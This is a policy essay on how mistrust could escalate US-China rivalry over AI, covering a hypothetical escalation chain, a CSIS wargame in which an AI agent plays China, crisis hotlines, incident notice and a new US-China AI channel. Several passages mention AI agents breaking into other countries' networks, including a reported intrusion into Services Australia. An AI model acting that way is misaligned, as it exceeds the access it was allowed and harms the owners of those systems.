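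Investigators might trace an intrusion at a Chinese power company or AI laboratory to servers that an American company rents. Many Chinese observers already treat leading American AI companies as arms of the state, so an explanation that a test had gone wrong might sound like an excuse. Each real accident also makes that excuse more useful to a government that has committed sabotage, which gives victims of accidents more reason to reject an honest explanation.

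### From a hardened data centre to a crisis

The table describes a hypothetical case in which neither government ever decides to attack an AI project. Washington and Beijing could swap roles at any step.

| Step | What the country taking it intends | How the other may read it | Where it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Washington orders laboratories to harden data centres and copy models to distant sites | Protection against drones and terrorists | Preparation for a bid for dominance, or for retaliation | Washington explains the plan beforehand and includes ordinary data centres, such as those of banks |
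| 2. After a theft, the laboratories stop publishing research | Keeping out thieves | Concealment of a breakthrough | An outside evaluator goes on publishing how fast the laboratories are advancing |
| 3. Chinese analysts, told to look for a breakthrough, report that one is likely | Sparing leaders a surprise | Washington does not know about this step | A separate team in Beijing argues the opposite case from the same evidence |
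| 4. Chinese hackers enter a laboratory's network to find out | Checking the report | Preparation for sabotage | Beijing keeps its spies out of systems whose failure would do damage |
| 5. A fault ruins a training run while the hackers are inside | Nothing, because it is an accident | An attack | Engineers find the cause before officials decide how to respond |
| 6. Washington disables the hackers' servers and puts bombers on alert | Punishing the attack and deterring another | The opening of a larger attack | Washington expels the hackers and tells Beijing what it will and won't do next |

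Several of these steps resemble separate events that have already happened. Drones have hit data centres this year, Anthropic has withheld evidence about its progress for commercial reasons, and Volt Typhoon has spent years inside American networks.

Mistrust can greatly raise the chance of a crisis because it makes every step in the chain of escalation more likely at once. If each of the five steps after the first had a 40% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have about a 1% chance of running to the end. In a year when worse relations doubled each step's chance to 80%, that figure would be about 33%, roughly thirty times as high.

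The best point to stop escalation is probably between the fifth and sixth steps. An officer who sees missiles on radar may have only minutes to respond, because the missiles could destroy the country's means of retaliating. A victim of suspected sabotage usually loses much less by waiting two weeks for its engineers to finish investigating, because it can still retaliate afterwards, with better evidence. That changes if leaders believe the intruders will strike again at other sites, or if the ruined run was their last chance to finish ahead of the rival. Governments could make waiting safer by using quiet years to practise cutting off intruders quickly without retaliating.

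The early steps are easier to explain than later ones, but their danger is harder to recognise. Officials in Washington would not see a wall around a data centre as the start of a crisis, so they might not think to tell Beijing about it.

### The same signs in a crisis over Taiwan

On July 21, 2026, the Washington think tank CSIS ran a game for members of two committees of the US House of Representatives. A bipartisan group played the American government, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played the Chinese government. CSIS had trained Red Kraken on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

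The game began in summer 2027, with Chinese forces effectively quarantining Taiwan under cover of an exercise. American intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks the United States would need to send forces to the region. Each side had a limited number of tokens to spread over ten areas. Five were traditional targets, such as ports and railways, and five involved digital and AI systems, including the software that plans military cargo. A side won an area in a given move if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

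Red Kraken first disrupted West Coast ports for roughly three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept running. It then also targeted logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers with the military. Finally, it targeted undefended AI systems that forecast demand and schedule cargo, including their training data and the links to their suppliers. CSIS concluded that Beijing could gain time this way while American leaders tried to work out whether China was signalling, preparing for war or starting an attack.

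That last move makes hidden access to an AI developer a less reliable sign of a plan against American AI. In peacetime, such access is more specific evidence of that plan than access to a port. But in this game, AI software was a sensible target in a war over Taiwan because it helped move American troops. If hackers in such a crisis broke into a company that both trained frontier models and sold planning tools to the military, Washington could not easily tell which of the two they wanted to stop. American officials worried about losing the AI race might then respond to an attack on cargo planning as if it were an attempt to stop American AI development.

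Beijing would have the same difficulty. The United States would be moving bombers, searching Chinese networks and protecting its own companies, all of which it would do even if its only aim were to defend Taiwan. A Chinese official who thought Washington had long wanted to destroy China's AI industry might believe it was using the crisis to do so. The official could be right, because a government that did want to attack an AI project might well wait for a crisis that gave its preparations another explanation.

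The game is better evidence of how American players leave gaps than of what China would do with them. CSIS thinks it demonstrated how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing, but that is hard to know without comparing the agent's choices with what Chinese leaders really decide. An agent that learned from past Chinese operations will tend to repeat them, and those operations stopped short of war.

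CSIS also wants American intelligence to keep extensive lists of indicators to track how adversaries adopt AI. Such lists could help if analysts, unlike RYAN's officers, record how often each sign appears in ordinary months and report which signs are missing.

### Direct lines

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link between their capitals in 1963, after diplomats had struggled to pass messages quickly enough during the Cuban missile crisis. A similar link could help at the fifth step of the invented case, when Washington would want to ask Beijing whether Chinese hackers had caused the fault. Beijing might lie, but an offer to withdraw the hackers or share technical evidence would be some evidence that it was not attacking, because a government in the middle of an attack would be unlikely to make such an offer.

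The main objection to crisis lines is that China has often not answered. When an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority in China. In August 2022 China suspended several military channels to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Some Chinese officials compare crisis lines to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed, because they think American ships and aircraft would take more risks near China if Washington could count on resolving an accident by phone. On that view, not answering is useful because it discourages those risks, so better equipment won't make China answer.

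### Notice of incidents

A state whose AI agent has broken into another country's systems could say so before the victim draws its own conclusions. Washington and Moscow set a precedent in 1971, when they agreed to tell each other immediately about any nuclear accident that could cause a detonation or be misread as an attack.

Advance notice works only if it reaches the people who need it. Norway told Russia and other countries weeks before it launched a research rocket in January 1995. The message never reached the Russian radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides opened the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear response. With much less at stake, OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat in the wrong inbox for a day and a half.

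A government also cannot notify a rival of an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the Australian break-in and another four to report it. Companies may be reluctant to report incidents because they fear lawsuits or embarrassment, so a government would have to require them to inform it quickly before it could promise to inform a rival. Australia's government has ordered a review of what AI companies should have to report.

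Washington might also have military reasons to keep quiet. Telling Beijing that an unreleased model had broken into a Chinese network would reveal that the model exists, how capable it is and which flaw it found. An early notice may also contain mistakes, as OpenAI's did, and a mistake that looks like a lie could make the victim more suspicious than silence would have. These are good reasons to keep a first notice short and mark what is still uncertain, but weaker reasons to give no notice at all, because a victim that discovers an unexplained intrusion by itself will usually assume something worse.

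### Declared red lines

If Beijing had said that only fully automated AI research would cross its red line, Washington could harden data centres with less fear of provoking it. A clearly stated red line can therefore reduce misreading at the start of an escalation.

A public red line can make later misreadings more dangerous, because the promise adds to the pressure to act on a doubtful alarm. In the ship case, officials could call off the boarding quietly because nobody outside the military knew about it. A president who had publicly promised to stop such a ship would have found it harder to wait for a second look. A private red line avoids some of this pressure, but it doesn't help much if the rival thinks it is a bluff or, in Jervis's terms, an ambitious state's pretext.

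### The US-China AI channel

In May 2026, President Trump and President Xi gave instructions to open talks on AI. They went further when they met in Washington in September, agreeing on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

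US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that he wanted the US-China dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. The alert channel would let each side warn the other directly about serious incidents. Trump had been less enthusiastic in September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

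A week after the speech, public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Since his government now uses that word for AI in general, an incident involving "super intelligence" could be almost anything from a chatbot's mistake to a runaway hacking agent.

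In late 2026 the channel is a political agreement with few public details. Its value would depend on practical details, such as whether someone who understands AI answers at any hour and can reach a leader within the hour. As Bessent describes it, the channel covers incidents involving a country's own models, so it could help if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company. It does not obviously cover a ruined training run that one side blames on the other's hackers, or a Chinese question about why American laboratories are building walls. The dialogue would be a better place for that question, if the two governments put such subjects on the agenda.

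Bessent also said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This might prevent a machine from launching a strike by itself, but it would not have prevented the false report about the Chinese ship, because an analyst wrote that report with a chatbot's help and people prepared the boarding. Requiring officials to check the evidence behind an AI-assisted report before they send forces would address that error more directly, and the United States could adopt this rule without China's agreement.

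Washington tightened restrictions on advanced AI chip sales to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the thaw. The new channel has yet to survive a serious quarrel, and China suspended older military channels in 2022 when relations were at their worst.
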